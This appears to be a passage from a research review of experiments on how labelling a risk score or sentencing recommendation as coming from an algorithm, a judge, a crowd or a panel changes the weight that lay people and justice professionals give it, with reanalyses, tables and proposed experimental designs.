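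The judge label probably also means something different to judges than to lay people. An online worker may defer to a judge with ten years on the bench because they have no such experience, whereas a judge with twenty years may see a less experienced colleague. The closest later test, *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025), found that professionals too used an algorithm's advice more than an experienced judge's when forecasting future offenses.

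The two 2022 articles may not be independent evidence about lay people. They share two authors and a forecasting task, and Waggoner and Kennedy write that they explore their average label effects further "in a separate paper". Waggoner and Kennedy's introductory statement about untrained forecasters also resembles the condition in which Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward told people that humans are just as good. This does not prove that the articles use the same participants, but it would be unwise to count the second as a replication of the first. No direct replication with lay people seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so researchers outside the group still need to test the ranking of algorithm, judge and crowd. Their labels should preferably give the same information about each source's experience and accuracy.

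## Justice professionals and mock jurors given advice from different sources

Law enforcement and legal professionals, like the lay forecasters, give a forecast of reoffending slightly more weight when they think it came from an algorithm than when they think it came from a judge. When they choose a prison sentence, they no longer give the algorithm more weight than the judge, and they follow the advice of a prosecutor or a probation officer most closely. Japanese mock jurors choosing between prison and a suspended sentence also showed no clear preference between advice from a judge and advice from an AI.

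Kennedy and colleagues ran the American experiments on professionals, and Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) reported the Japanese experiments on mock jurors in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*. Every participant in both papers received advice, so the results can't show whether receiving advice affects decisions, only whether its named source does.

### The professionals

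The survey company Surveys USA recruited 1,019 people with experience in law enforcement or the law between October 14 and November 12, 2022. Lawyers and law students made up 42 percent of the sample, paralegals 31 percent, law enforcement 29 percent and people in other legal jobs 22 percent. Only 29 people (2.8 percent) had experience as judges. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some people had held several of these roles. All 1,019 took part in three experiments.

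The study included only 29 judges, or about ten per label if divided evenly among the three labels. That is too few to analyze separately, and Kennedy and colleagues left them out of their comparison of professions. The study is therefore much better evidence about lawyers, paralegals and police than about judges.

The sample also wasn't limited to people who practice criminal law, or to people who had used a risk tool. Kennedy and colleagues didn't screen for experience with algorithms because their earlier interviews suggested that most legal professionals don't realize that the tools they often use are algorithms or AI. If that's right, the word "algorithm" in an experiment may make participants notice something they would overlook in a real presentence report.

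### Forecasting reoffending

The first experiment closely followed the experiments with lay people and again used eight Broward County defendants, but it asked participants to estimate the chance of another felony within two years. The judge and algorithm labels were almost the same as before, but the judge's ten years of experience were now in "adjudicating criminal charges of both adults and minors". The crowd label became a "previous survey of 286 people like yourself".

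The table compares the survey and the algorithm with the judge.

| Label | Weight of advice | Final distance from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.06 higher (p < .01) | About 1 point closer (p > .05) |
| Survey | 0.12 lower (p < .001) | 6 points further (p < .001) |

Kennedy and colleagues plot their confidence intervals in figures, but the p-values in their text limit how wide those intervals can be. A difference of 0.06 with p < .01 must have a standard error below about 0.023, so its 95 percent interval lies within 0.01 to 0.11. The same calculation puts the interval for the judge's lead over the survey within 0.05 to 0.19. The interval for the 1-point difference in distance includes zero. These p-values are more trustworthy than those from the lay regression in the previous section, because this model accounts for each person having made eight forecasts.

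People gave clearly more weight to advice labeled as the algorithm's than to advice labeled as the judge's, but their final estimates were not clearly closer to it. Since the researchers assigned labels at random, the gap between first estimates and advice should be about the same under each label, and an extra weight of 0.06 should close about 6 percent of it. If that brings people 1 point closer to the advice, the typical gap is about 17 points. But the judge's lead over the survey (0.12 in weight, 6 points in distance) implies a typical gap of about 50 points, so the two estimates of the gap can't both be right.

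This may be because the algorithm's extra weight came mostly from forecasts that were already near the advice, where a revision of two or three points is a large share of the gap. Chance could also explain it, because the 1-point figure is imprecise. Either way, naming an algorithm instead of a judge as the source seems to have changed the average forecast very little.

The algorithm's lead in weight was the same as among lay people in the earlier experiments, but the judge's lead over the survey was larger (0.12 compared with 0.07). It's unclear how professionals interpreted the survey label, though. Kennedy and colleagues call this source both "peers" and "the public", and a lawyer who reads "people like yourself" could reasonably imagine either 286 lawyers or 286 ordinary respondents. Discounting the ordinary respondents would be easier to defend than discounting the lawyers.

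Respondents mostly trusted their own judgment, and about 79 percent gave the advice less than half weight, whoever it came from. Their written comments suggest one reason the judge label may impress professionals less than intended. A lawyer with almost 40 years of practice, who had received the judge's advice, wrote that a current local judge "was in diapers when I passed the bar."

The comments were also a poor guide to what people had done. One respondent wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" but had given the algorithm's forecasts no weight. Kennedy and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the mismatch, so they don't show how common it is.

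Kennedy and colleagues found no significant differences between the professions. They expect algorithms to spread further through the justice system because professionals are willing to use advice from algorithms. But professionals who say in a survey that they would use this advice may not use it at work. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment in which they gave public defenders new software for predicting sentences. They call the experiment a failure in some regards and argue that the law may change more slowly than people commonly think. The experiment was about adopting a tool and didn't test how the named source of a score affects its use.

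A second experiment was about whether to issue a search warrant. Support for the warrant was about 5 percent higher when the match came from either facial recognition software or an eyewitness than when it came from an anonymous informant.

### Recommending a sentence

In the third experiment, respondents read about a defendant who had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to transport cocaine. He had no criminal record and had accepted responsibility. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years in prison, but the judge could go above or below that range. A source then described him as a low risk for reoffending and recommended 2 years. Respondents chose a sentence of 1 to 20 years.

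The source was one of the following:

- the prosecutors in the case
- a judge with more than 10 years' experience
- an algorithm developed by judges and computer scientists
- a probation officer

Respondents stayed closest to the recommendation when it came from the probation officer or the prosecutors, with no statistical difference between those two. They moved significantly further from it when it came from the judge or the algorithm, mostly by choosing longer sentences. Kennedy and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in a figure. They compare each source with the probation officer but don't test whether the judge and the algorithm were equivalent, so their conclusion that respondents valued those two equally rests on two similar estimates. They call the probation officer "experienced" in their introduction, but in the vignette only the judge is described as experienced.

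Kennedy and colleagues offer three explanations. People may trust algorithms to make forecasts but not to make judgments. Respondents may have seen the prosecutor and the probation officer as adversaries of the defendant, and so taken a lenient recommendation from them more seriously. And American courts don't yet use AI to recommend sentence lengths, so respondents may have doubted an unfamiliar tool.

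The second explanation works well for prosecutors, who usually ask for more prison time, but it's less convincing for probation officers, whom the federal courts describe as independent investigators. A simpler possibility is that advising on sentences is already part of a probation officer's job, whereas a second judge who has "evaluated the case" has no obvious role at a sentencing hearing. Repeating the experiment with a recommendation above the guidelines would help test the second explanation. If prosecutors were persuasive because their recommendation was surprising, they should have much less influence when they ask for 20 years.

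The first explanation depends on a real difference between predicting reoffending and choosing a sentence. A prediction turns out right or wrong, so the main reason to follow a source is that it's likely to be accurate. A sentence also expresses what the defendant deserves, and nobody can later check whether a 2-year sentence was correct.

Risk is only one of the things that determine a sentence, so a label's effect on perceived risk could be too small to see in the sentence. Suppose a respondent thinks the crime deserves 4 years and adds one year for every 20 percentage points of risk. If her own risk estimate is 30 points above the source's, giving the source an extra weight of 0.06 lowers her estimate by a further 1.8 points, which shortens the sentence by about a month. That difference would be almost impossible to detect on a scale from 1 to 20 years. The algorithm's small advantage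 over the judge could therefore disappear from the sentencing results even if respondents trusted both sources as much as before.

But that can't explain why the probation officer and the prosecutors did better. If respondents had used the advice only to update their view of the risk, their trust in each source's ability to assess risk would have had to differ very widely to separate those two from the judge. It seems more likely that respondents were reacting to the recommended sentence itself. The vignette attributes the risk rating and the recommendation to the same source, so the experiment can't show which of them the label affected.

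### A judge and an AI that disagree

In two preregistered online experiments, Watamura and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves as jurors in Japan, where lay judges sit with professional judges and help decide both the verdict and the sentence. Each participant read about one killing and the conflicting rulings of a judge and an AI. In each experiment, half of the participants read that the judge favored prison and the AI favored a suspended sentence, and the other half read the reverse.

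The instructions described the judge as "a very experienced veteran" and the AI as having learned from a great deal of case law, and told participants that both had the same information about the defendant. Participants then gave their own decision on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

In the first experiment, participants read about a woman who had strangled her sleeping husband. Some read that he had regularly beaten her, and others that he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. In the second, participants read about an unemployed man who had killed his elderly mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because he resented her pressure to leave the house. Watamura and colleagues predicted that participants would side with the judge more than the AI when there were mitigating circumstances, because people tend to think AI can't understand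 emotional and moral considerations.

The prediction failed in both experiments. Mitigating circumstances lowered the average answer substantially, from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. Whether the judge or the AI favored prison made no significant difference (p = .75 and p = .10), and the two factors did not interact significantly (p = .49 and p = .69).

In *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, Xie (2026) reanalyzed the public data and estimated each effect in points on the 8-point scale, with 95 percent intervals.

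| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 787 | 860 |
| Mitigating circumstances | −1.76 (−2.08 to −1.45) | −2.37 (−2.64 to −2.09) |
| Judge, rather than AI, favors prison | 0.04 (−0.28 to 0.35) | −0.24 (−0.51 to 0.04) |
| Extra effect of the judge when there are mitigating circumstances | 0.21 (−0.41 to 0.84) | 0.11 (−0.44 to 0.66) |

A positive number in the third row means that participants leaned toward the judge. In the second experiment, they leaned slightly toward the AI, if at all. Xie also ran equivalence tests to check whether the effects were small enough to count as negligible. With a cutoff of 0.2 standard deviations, or a little under half a point, the test was significant for the first experiment (p = .003) and narrowly missed significance for the second (p = .051).

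Only the last row bears on the preregistered hypothesis, and its intervals are much wider. The first experiment's data are compatible with mitigating circumstances shifting participants toward the judge by as much as 0.84 points. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the average preference is small than that mitigating circumstances don't affect it.

Even a preference of exactly zero would leave open whether participants used the advice at all. Suppose the judge's ruling moves people *j* points toward whatever the judge favors, the AI's ruling moves them *a* points toward whatever the AI favors, and the average answer without any advice would be *b*. Then

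average answer when the judge favors prison = *b* + *j* − *a*

average answer when the AI favors prison = *b* − *j* + *a*

and the difference between the two groups is 2(*j* − *a*). A difference of zero means that *j* and *a* are equal. They could both be 2 points, in which case participants relied heavily on each source and the rulings cancelled out, or they could both be zero. Watamura and colleagues write that participants deferred equally to the judge and the AI, but equal neglect would produce the same data. A group that received no advice wouldn't settle this, because its average would also be *b* if *j* and *a* were equal. One would need groups that saw only one ruling, or two rulings that agreed.

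Many participants may also not have noticed who had ruled what. The manipulation check covered only the mitigating circumstances, so it didn't test this. Many seem not to have read carefully either. In the first experiment, 948 of 1,735 participants (55 percent) got at least one of three factual questions wrong, such as whether the woman had used a knife, as did 871 of 1,731 (50 percent) in the second. Watamura and colleagues excluded these participants, but had expected to exclude only about 30 percent. The exclusions don't seem to have caused the null result, since Xie also found no significant label effect in the full samples.

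Watamura and colleagues suggest that people value objectivity in criminal trials, which may have offset their usual reluctance to rely on a machine. Familiarity with tools like ChatGPT may also have reduced that reluctance. They also suggest that the facts of these killings mattered so much to participants that the source of the advice had little effect. This last explanation fits the data best, because mitigating circumstances had such a large effect, but the experiments did not test the explanations against each other.

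### Task, participants or country

The two papers are more compatible than they look. The algorithm's lead over the judge in the American study comes from forecasting, and the Japanese study had no forecasting task. Both studies had similar tasks in which people chose a sentence, and neither detected a difference between a judge and an algorithm or AI on those tasks.

| | Forecast, US professionals | Sentence, US professionals | Sentence, Japanese mock jurors |
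|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Chance of a new felony within two years | Prison term, 1 to 20 years | Suspended sentence or prison, 8-point scale |
| Cases per person | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer before seeing advice | Yes | No | No |
| Advice | A percentage | Low risk, 2 years | One source for prison, the other for suspension |
| Description of the algorithm or AI | Based on thousands of past defendants' records | Developed by judges and computer scientists | Learned from a great deal of case law |
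| Judge compared with algorithm or AI | Algorithm 0.06 higher in weight | About equal | No significant difference |

The first two columns involve the same 1,019 people, so neither the participants nor the country can explain why the algorithm did better in one than in the other. The change in task is the obvious explanation, but several other things changed too. In the sentencing experiment, the algorithm's label no longer mentioned thousands of past records, the kind of detail lay people said they cared about most. Respondents also gave no initial answer, so Kennedy and colleagues could measure only how far the final sentence was from the advice. The algorithm's lead over the judge in forecasting wasn't significant on that kind of measure either.

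The evidence that the task matters is at most suggestive. A cleaner test would give everyone the same case and labels, then ask half for the probability of reoffending and half for a sentence.

The type of participant doesn't seem to matter much for forecasting, because American professionals and lay people ranked the three sources in the same order. For sentencing, the effects of profession and country can't be separated, because the Americans were professionals and the Japanese participants were lay people. The experiments also involved different crimes, and the Americans saw advice from one source while the Japanese participants saw conflicting advice from two. Giving the cocaine case to lay Americans would isolate the effect of profession, and giving it to lay people in Japan as well would isolate the effect of country.

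In another Japanese study, *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, Fujita and Watamura studied two samples of 1,384 and 596 people and report that the content of a legal dispute systematically affects whether people prefer an AI or a human to decide it. That preference is about who should decide the dispute rather than whose advice to use.

In an earlier experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, as Watamura and colleagues describe it, Japanese participants sentenced a defendant for robbery and homicide. They followed advice from both human experts and an AI, but followed the human experts more when a heavier sentence was at issue. Japanese mock jurors therefore don't always treat human and AI advice alike. The American sentencing experiment could not have shown the same pattern, because every source in it recommended leniency.

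## One person or a group as the named source

People tend to give a group's estimate more weight than one person's, but less than its likely accuracy justifies, and they respond only weakly to the size of the group. The experiments behind these findings did not involve risk scores, so any conclusion about whether people would treat a parole panel's score differently from the same score given by one assessor is an inference.

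### What "a panel" may mean

"A panel put the risk at 60 percent" could describe very different procedures. Three people might have written down 40, 60 and 80 without conferring, and a clerk might have averaged them. The three might have met, argued and settled on 60. Or a parole board with the legal power to release the prisoner might have adopted 60 as its own figure, perhaps after a single officer calculated it.

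Each procedure gives a reader different reasons to follow the number. When people estimate separately and their estimates are combined, their errors partly cancel. In a discussion, one member may mention a fact that the others missed, but a forceful member may talk the others into a mistake. People have a reason to go along with a parole board even if they doubt its forecast, because it has the legal power to refuse release.

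How people respond to one of these labels therefore doesn't show how they would respond to the others. The crowd label came last in the forecasting experiments, but Waggoner and Kennedy's crowd had no claimed expertise, no discussion and no authority. Any of these might make a parole board rank much higher. Real boards also don't fit neatly into one description. For example, a Texas panel, whose members vote in turn, has legal power but might not average its members' judgments or discuss the case.

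### Why an average can deserve more weight

Averaging people's estimates reduces error because independent errors tend to fall on both sides of the truth, as *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* explains. If one person guesses 20 points too high and another 10 points too low, their average is only 5 points too high. But people who read the same file often err in the same direction, and averaging can't remove a shared error.

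Suppose that *n* people make unbiased estimates, that each person's error has variance *v*, and that any two people's errors have correlation *r*. Adding up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = *v*(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. The table shows the standard deviation of the average's error, in percentage points, when each person's error has a standard deviation of 20.

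| People | No shared error (*r* = 0) | Some shared error (*r* = 0.3) | Mostly shared error (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 14.6 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 16.9 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 11.0 | 16.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from one person to three removes 5.4 points of error, and going from three to three hundred removes only another 3.6. Three board members who read the same case summary may be closer to the last column, where a panel is barely better than one person. Averaging also doesn't remove bias that the members share, so if all three overestimate risk by 10 points, their average does too.

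The same assumptions give a benchmark for the weight of advice. If the reader is as accurate as each member of the group, and the reader's errors are as correlated with the members' errors as those are with each other, the best final estimate is a plain average of everyone's estimates, including the reader's. The group should then get a weight of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 for one person, 0.75 for three and almost 1 for three hundred.

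Someone who ignores group size and always gives a group's advice a weight of 0.5 loses little accuracy when the group is a three-member parole panel, but more when it is a crowd. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of that person's final error is 14.6 points after advice from three people, compared with a best possible 13.8. After advice from three hundred, it is 13.8, compared with a best possible 11.0.

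The formula doesn't cover groups whose members talk before giving a number. Discussion can reduce each person's error, but it can also make their errors more alike. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2014), participants estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest building, and some then discussed the questions online before estimating again. Discussion made their estimates more accurate and brought them closer together. But *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, which draws on more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people, reports that social influence sometimes led to herding and made the crowd less accurate.

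The two methods can also work together. In a 2018 paper discussed in Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Joaquin Navajas and coauthors concluded that the pooled results of a few small debates were more accurate than those of a large crowd. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer concluded that whether groups or individuals are more biased depends on the type and size of the bias, the size of the group and, above all, how the group reaches its judgment. A reader who sees only a panel's final number usually doesn't know these details.

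### Do people give groups enough weight?

In four studies reported in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009), participants rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones when asked directly. When they revised their own estimates after receiving advice, they relied more on groups than on individuals, but group size made only a modest difference. Most gave too much weight to their initial beliefs and too little to the group's better judgment. Because people seem to act little on their belief that larger groups are more accurate, a survey asking whether a panel is more reliable than one officer could overstate the effect of a panel label. Granovskiy and colleagues (2015) similarly note that people underuse advice most when it comes from a relatively large number of peers.

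In *They don't Know Better than I do*, Yonah and Kessler (2021) asked participants to judge whether a cloud of mostly random dots was drifting left or right. After each of ten practice rounds, participants saw how a group of other people had supposedly answered. They then made one final judgment for a $2 bonus, choosing either to watch the dots or to see the group's answers. Individuals were right about 67 percent of the time, while the majority of 20 independent people with that accuracy would be right about 91 percent.

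Most participants still chose to watch the dots. Yonah and Kessler then changed one feature at a time in four further experiments.

| Version | Participants | Chose the group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 20 | 106 | 34.0% |
| Group of 20, practice dots moved completely at random | 101 | 55.4% |
| Group of 200 | 101 | 47.5% |
| Group of 20, advising someone else what to choose | 102 | 29.4% |
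| Group of 20, correct answer shown after each practice round | 100 | 32.0% |

Increasing the group from 20 to 200 raised the share choosing it by about 14 percentage points (p = .041). The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the 95 percent interval runs from just above 0 to about 27 points and Yonah and Kessler recruited the two samples separately. The participants' priorities were also odd, since switching from their own eyes to a group of 20 would have improved their chances by about 24 points, while the extra 180 people could add only about 9 more. More than half declined to use even the larger group.

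Overconfidence may explain part of this. In the first experiment, people who chose to watch the dots had reported 72 percent confidence on average during practice, and those who chose the group had reported 55 percent, but both had been right about 69 percent of the time. An officer who has interviewed a prisoner may be similarly confident in their own impression. But a reader of a risk score can combine it with their own view. Yonah and Kessler's participants could not do this, so the percentages in the table are not weights of advice.

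Yaniv and colleagues (2012) argue that people who already hold an opinion give others' opinions proportionally less weight than their own. Most experiments on the weight of advice ask participants for a first estimate, which may itself reduce the weight they give to the advice. A parole board member who sees the risk score before forming a view might therefore use it more than these experiments suggest, whether the score comes from one person or a panel.

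The wider evidence on group size is mixed. Mercier and Morin (2019), in *Majority rules*, review a meta-analysis of experiments in which people answered difficult perceptual questions in private. Participants were more likely to adopt an answer when more people had given it. But when researchers presented the majority as a statistic, such as a polling percentage, people sometimes moved toward the majority's view and sometimes away from it. "The average of 300 people" is also a statistic, so it may affect readers less than many separate answers would.

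A single number also hides disagreement. Mercier and Morin report that people repeatedly moved further toward advisors' opinions when the advisors agreed closely with each other. Three assessors who say 58, 60 and 62 have the same average as three who say 30, 60 and 90, but a reader who saw the separate estimates would probably give the first group more weight. A court report that prints only "panel estimate: 60 percent" leaves out how closely the assessors agreed.

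### Separate advisors or a committee

Calling several people a committee can make them less persuasive. In a 1987 experiment by Harkins and Petty, which Mercier and Morin describe, students read arguments about the organization of an academic exam. The arguments supposedly came either from three students thinking independently or from a committee of three. The three independent students were more persuasive than the committee, which was no more persuasive than a single student. Similarly, Wilder found in 1977 that four people were least persuasive as one group, more persuasive as two pairs, and most persuasive as four individuals.

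These experiments give some reason to expect that naming a panel as the source would add little to the weight of a risk score. The evidence is indirect, because participants judged arguments rather than a number, and the committees had no special training or legal power. If people discounted the committee because they assumed its members had influenced each other, the discount could be sensible, since members who copy one person's opinion add little information to it.

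People do not consistently allow for errors that several sources share. Mercier and Morin cite a study in which participants were told that forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8 but did not adjust for it, and other studies of correlated opinions found the same failure. People did better when they were told specifically how others had formed their opinions. In one experiment, participants trusted three informants more when each had separate evidence than when all three relied on the same piece, although they still gave the shared evidence too much weight. A label that reads "three members read the same file" might therefore work better than one that gives a correlation.

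Official power could even reduce a group's influence. In an experiment by Conway and Schaller, participants played an executive making a purchase. They were more likely to reject their colleagues' choice when one boss had ordered them all to make it. The boss held the power in this case, so a board that decides freely may not lose influence in the same way. But a reader who suspects that board members follow a chair's instructions has good reason to give three votes no more weight than one.

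### Judges who consulted their colleagues

In sentencing councils, some American federal judges heard several colleagues' views before passing sentence. *Sentencing Councils in the Federal Courts* (Phillips, 1980) describes these consultations as formal but nonbinding, so one judge still made the decision. The councils are closer to real practice than an online experiment, but their advice concerned sentences rather than risk scores, and researchers did not vary who had supposedly given it.

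The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) compared sentences before and after courts in Chicago, Detroit and Brooklyn introduced councils, with a Philadelphia court that had no council as a rough comparison. It covered 8,520 cases from 1955 to 1969 and measured disparity, the variation in sentences for similar defendants, separately for several crimes and types of sentence.

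| Court | Categories | Disparity fell | No change | Disparity rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Detroit | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Brooklyn | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

If judges had moved steadily toward a shared group view, disparity should have fallen more often. The researchers suggest that the way the Brooklyn council worked may explain its results. It had three judges, handled many cases quickly while other judges waited in line, and showed little concern when members disagreed. Judges may have learned how much they disagreed without a chance to resolve their differences. The researchers thought there were too few councils for a conclusive finding.

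The results can't be converted into a weight of advice. Disparity could persist even if every judge followed their own council closely, because different councils might advise different sentences, and it could change for reasons unrelated to the councils. The study concerns the effect of consultation, not a label effect or the presence effect of a risk score.

In parole, the readers of the score are often a group too. A researcher writes in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* that pairs of people underweight outside advice even more than individuals do. A parole panel might therefore give any source less weight than its members would individually.

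### An experiment that would separate the causes

A suitable experiment would give every participant the same prisoner's file and the same score of 60 percent, then measure the weight of advice. Only the description of the source would change, and each of the following features would vary independently.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One person | Three people |
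| Expertise | Ten years of experience assessing risk | No training in assessing risk |
| Official power | Can legally order release | Can only give an opinion |

This produces eight labels. Researchers should also split each three-person label in two, which makes twelve. Some participants would be told that the three people made separate estimates and a clerk averaged them. Others would be told that the three discussed the case and agreed on a number. Comparing the two versions would show whether people treat a panel differently from a small crowd with the same expertise and power.

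If participants think the board will decide the prisoner's release whatever they say, the power label also implies that their answer doesn't matter. One solution is to ask every participant to forecast risk for a supervision plan that the source doesn't control. Researchers could then vary the source's power over release without changing who makes the decision at hand.

The number of sources and their expertise may interact even if people have no special attitude toward panels. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) found that a source's credibility multiplied the effect of its information, and that the information had less effect when another source was more credible. In one of the experiments, described by Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), students valued used cars from a published price and an estimate by one of three people who had examined the car. The results fit a model in which each source's influence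 depends on its share of the total weight.

Suppose a reader applies that model to a panel, counting their own opinion and each untrained assessor's as 1, and each trained assessor's as 2. One assessor gets a weight of 1/2 if untrained and 2/3 if trained, a gain of 0.17. Three assessors together get 3/4 if untrained and 6/7 if trained, a gain of 0.11. Expertise would seem to matter less for a panel, even though the reader applied the same rule in both cases.

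The lay forecasting results imply that weights have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. The experiment would therefore need about 580 participants, giving one forecast each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.07 between one person and three. Detecting an interaction of the same size between number and expertise would take about 2,300 participants. Kennedy and colleagues recruited too few judges to analyze separately, so a first test would probably have to use lay people. A later study could ask a smaller group of judges and parole board members to assess several cases each, with fewer labels.

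## Perceived accuracy, perceived fairness and warnings

The label on a risk score may change its influence because people use the label to judge how good the score is. Experiments outside criminal justice support part of this explanation. People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to rely on its numbers more than on the same numbers from ordinary people. After seeing its mistakes, they rate the algorithm below a human who made the same mistakes. But in an experiment on risk scores, official warnings changed people's estimates of risk without detectably changing their decisions.

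### Algorithm appreciation

"Algorithm appreciation" is a tendency to rely more on advice when it seems to come from an algorithm than when it seems to come from a person. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) introduced the term to contrast with "algorithm aversion", the opposite tendency, which many researchers had taken for granted. The study measured how much weight people gave to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or from a person.

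| Task | Participants | Human source | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 48 other people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a person's weight again | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
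| A later visual estimate | 671 | One of 314 past participants | 0.24 | 0.34 |

In the first four rows, both groups saw the same advice, so the labels caused the differences. The first row isolates the effect of the word "algorithm" better than the experiments on reoffending do, because its two labels describe almost the same thing. One group read that "an algorithm ran calculations based on estimates of participants from a past study", and the other read that the number was those participants' average. Both labels were true, since the algorithm only took the average. In the experiments on reoffending, the algorithm's label also mentioned thousands of past records.

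Participants in the first experiment also rated the chance that their own estimate was within 10 pounds of the truth. Their confidence rose by 8.6 percentage points after advice labeled as an algorithm's and by 4.5 points after advice labeled as other people's. They apparently thought the algorithm was more accurate, although both sources had given the same number. By the error-variance benchmark, weights of 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people are consistent with believing that the people's typical error was about 1.4 times the algorithm's.

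In the last row, the sources themselves differed. Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one person, whereas the algorithm drew on the estimates of all 314. The advice also differed, so the result isn't purely an effect of the label. For the most accurate estimates, participants should have given the person a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm a weight of about 1. They correctly gave the algorithm more weight, but the difference was only 0.10 instead of about 0.5.

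Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a judgment and decision-making mailing list, to predict the results of the romantic attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it about 0.12 less.

### People's own judgment, and experts

A judge reading a risk score usually weighs it against her own view of the defendant rather than a stranger's. Logg and colleagues tested a similar choice with 403 participants, who had to rank a US state by its number of airline passengers. Before making any estimate, participants chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88 percent chose a statistical model's, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own.

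Participants' confidence ratings followed the same order, at 3.76 for the model, 2.86 for themselves and 2.53 for another participant. This fits the idea that people follow the source they expect to be most accurate. However, the instructions called the model "sophisticated" and credited it to "thoughtful analysts", so participants may have been responding to the praise as much as to the type of source.

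Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 US national security professionals on four tasks: guessing the weight of a person in a photograph, and forecasting Tesla's deliveries, international sanctions over a cyberattack and the timing of Brexit. The online workers gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as human, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = .025). Only about 35 professionals saw each label, so the study is better evidence that the label affected them less than that it had no effect on them.

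Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals became less accurate by ignoring the algorithm. That conclusion depends on three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them, giving a 12 percent chance to sanctions that came in the last days of 2016. Its forecast for Tesla was good, but Tesla missed the threshold in the question by fewer than 4,000 cars. If sales had been slightly higher, ignoring the advice might have looked like the right choice.

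Later experiments with justice professionals only partly match this result, because they still gave slightly more weight to an algorithm's forecasts than to a judge's. Expertise may lead people to discount all advice, but it may not always remove the effect of the label.

Another limit is that the human advisors in most of Logg and colleagues' experiments were ordinary participants. They acknowledge that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) also reviews studies in which people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as detecting humor or planning a wedding. Sentencing may seem to need them too, which would fit the finding that the algorithm lost its lead over the judge when professionals moved from forecasting to sentencing.

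### After the first mistake

Mok and colleagues' own experiment was about loans. They recruited 245 online workers in the United States, of whom 179 passed a comprehension check and finished the study. Each participant saw ten loan applicants, with an estimate of each one's chance of repaying. Half read that the estimates came from a "statistical model" and half that they came from a "credit analyst". For each applicant, participants first guessed whether the assessor was right, then learned whether the applicant had repaid, and then rated the assessment.

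The second factor in this two-by-two design was bias. In every condition the assessor was wrong about four of the ten applicants, who all repaid after being given only about a 5 percent chance of doing so. In the unbiased version, two of the four were women and two were men. In the biased version, all four were women, so the assessor was right about every man but only one of the five women.

The table shows how far ratings of the model fell below ratings of the analyst, in standard deviations of the analyst's ratings.

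| What participants rated | After all ten applicants | Average during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.27 lower | 0.41 lower |
| Fairness | 0.33 lower | 0.32 lower |
| Ease of understanding | 0.41 lower | 0.31 lower (not significant) |
| Trust with real loan decisions | 0.53 lower | 0.34 lower |

With so few participants, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction. The gap in trust is therefore fairly reliable, but the final gaps in accuracy and fairness could be close to zero. The gap in understanding is odd, because participants saw the same information about the applicants under both labels and were not told how either assessor worked. They may have assumed that an analyst had reasons they could understand.

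The timing of the ratings may explain why the results seem to contradict algorithm appreciation. Before the first error, participants rated the model and the analyst about equally. Afterward, the model's ratings were lower by 0.40 for accuracy and 0.34 for fairness. Logg and colleagues' participants revised their estimates without first learning whether the advice was right. Logg and colleagues point out that a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had also found that people turned against an algorithm after seeing it err.

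Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a similar experiment. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin asked 160 students to forecast hospital room schedules with advice from a computer or a human specialist. Halfway through, the advice became faulty, and the students abandoned the computer's advice more quickly than the specialist's.

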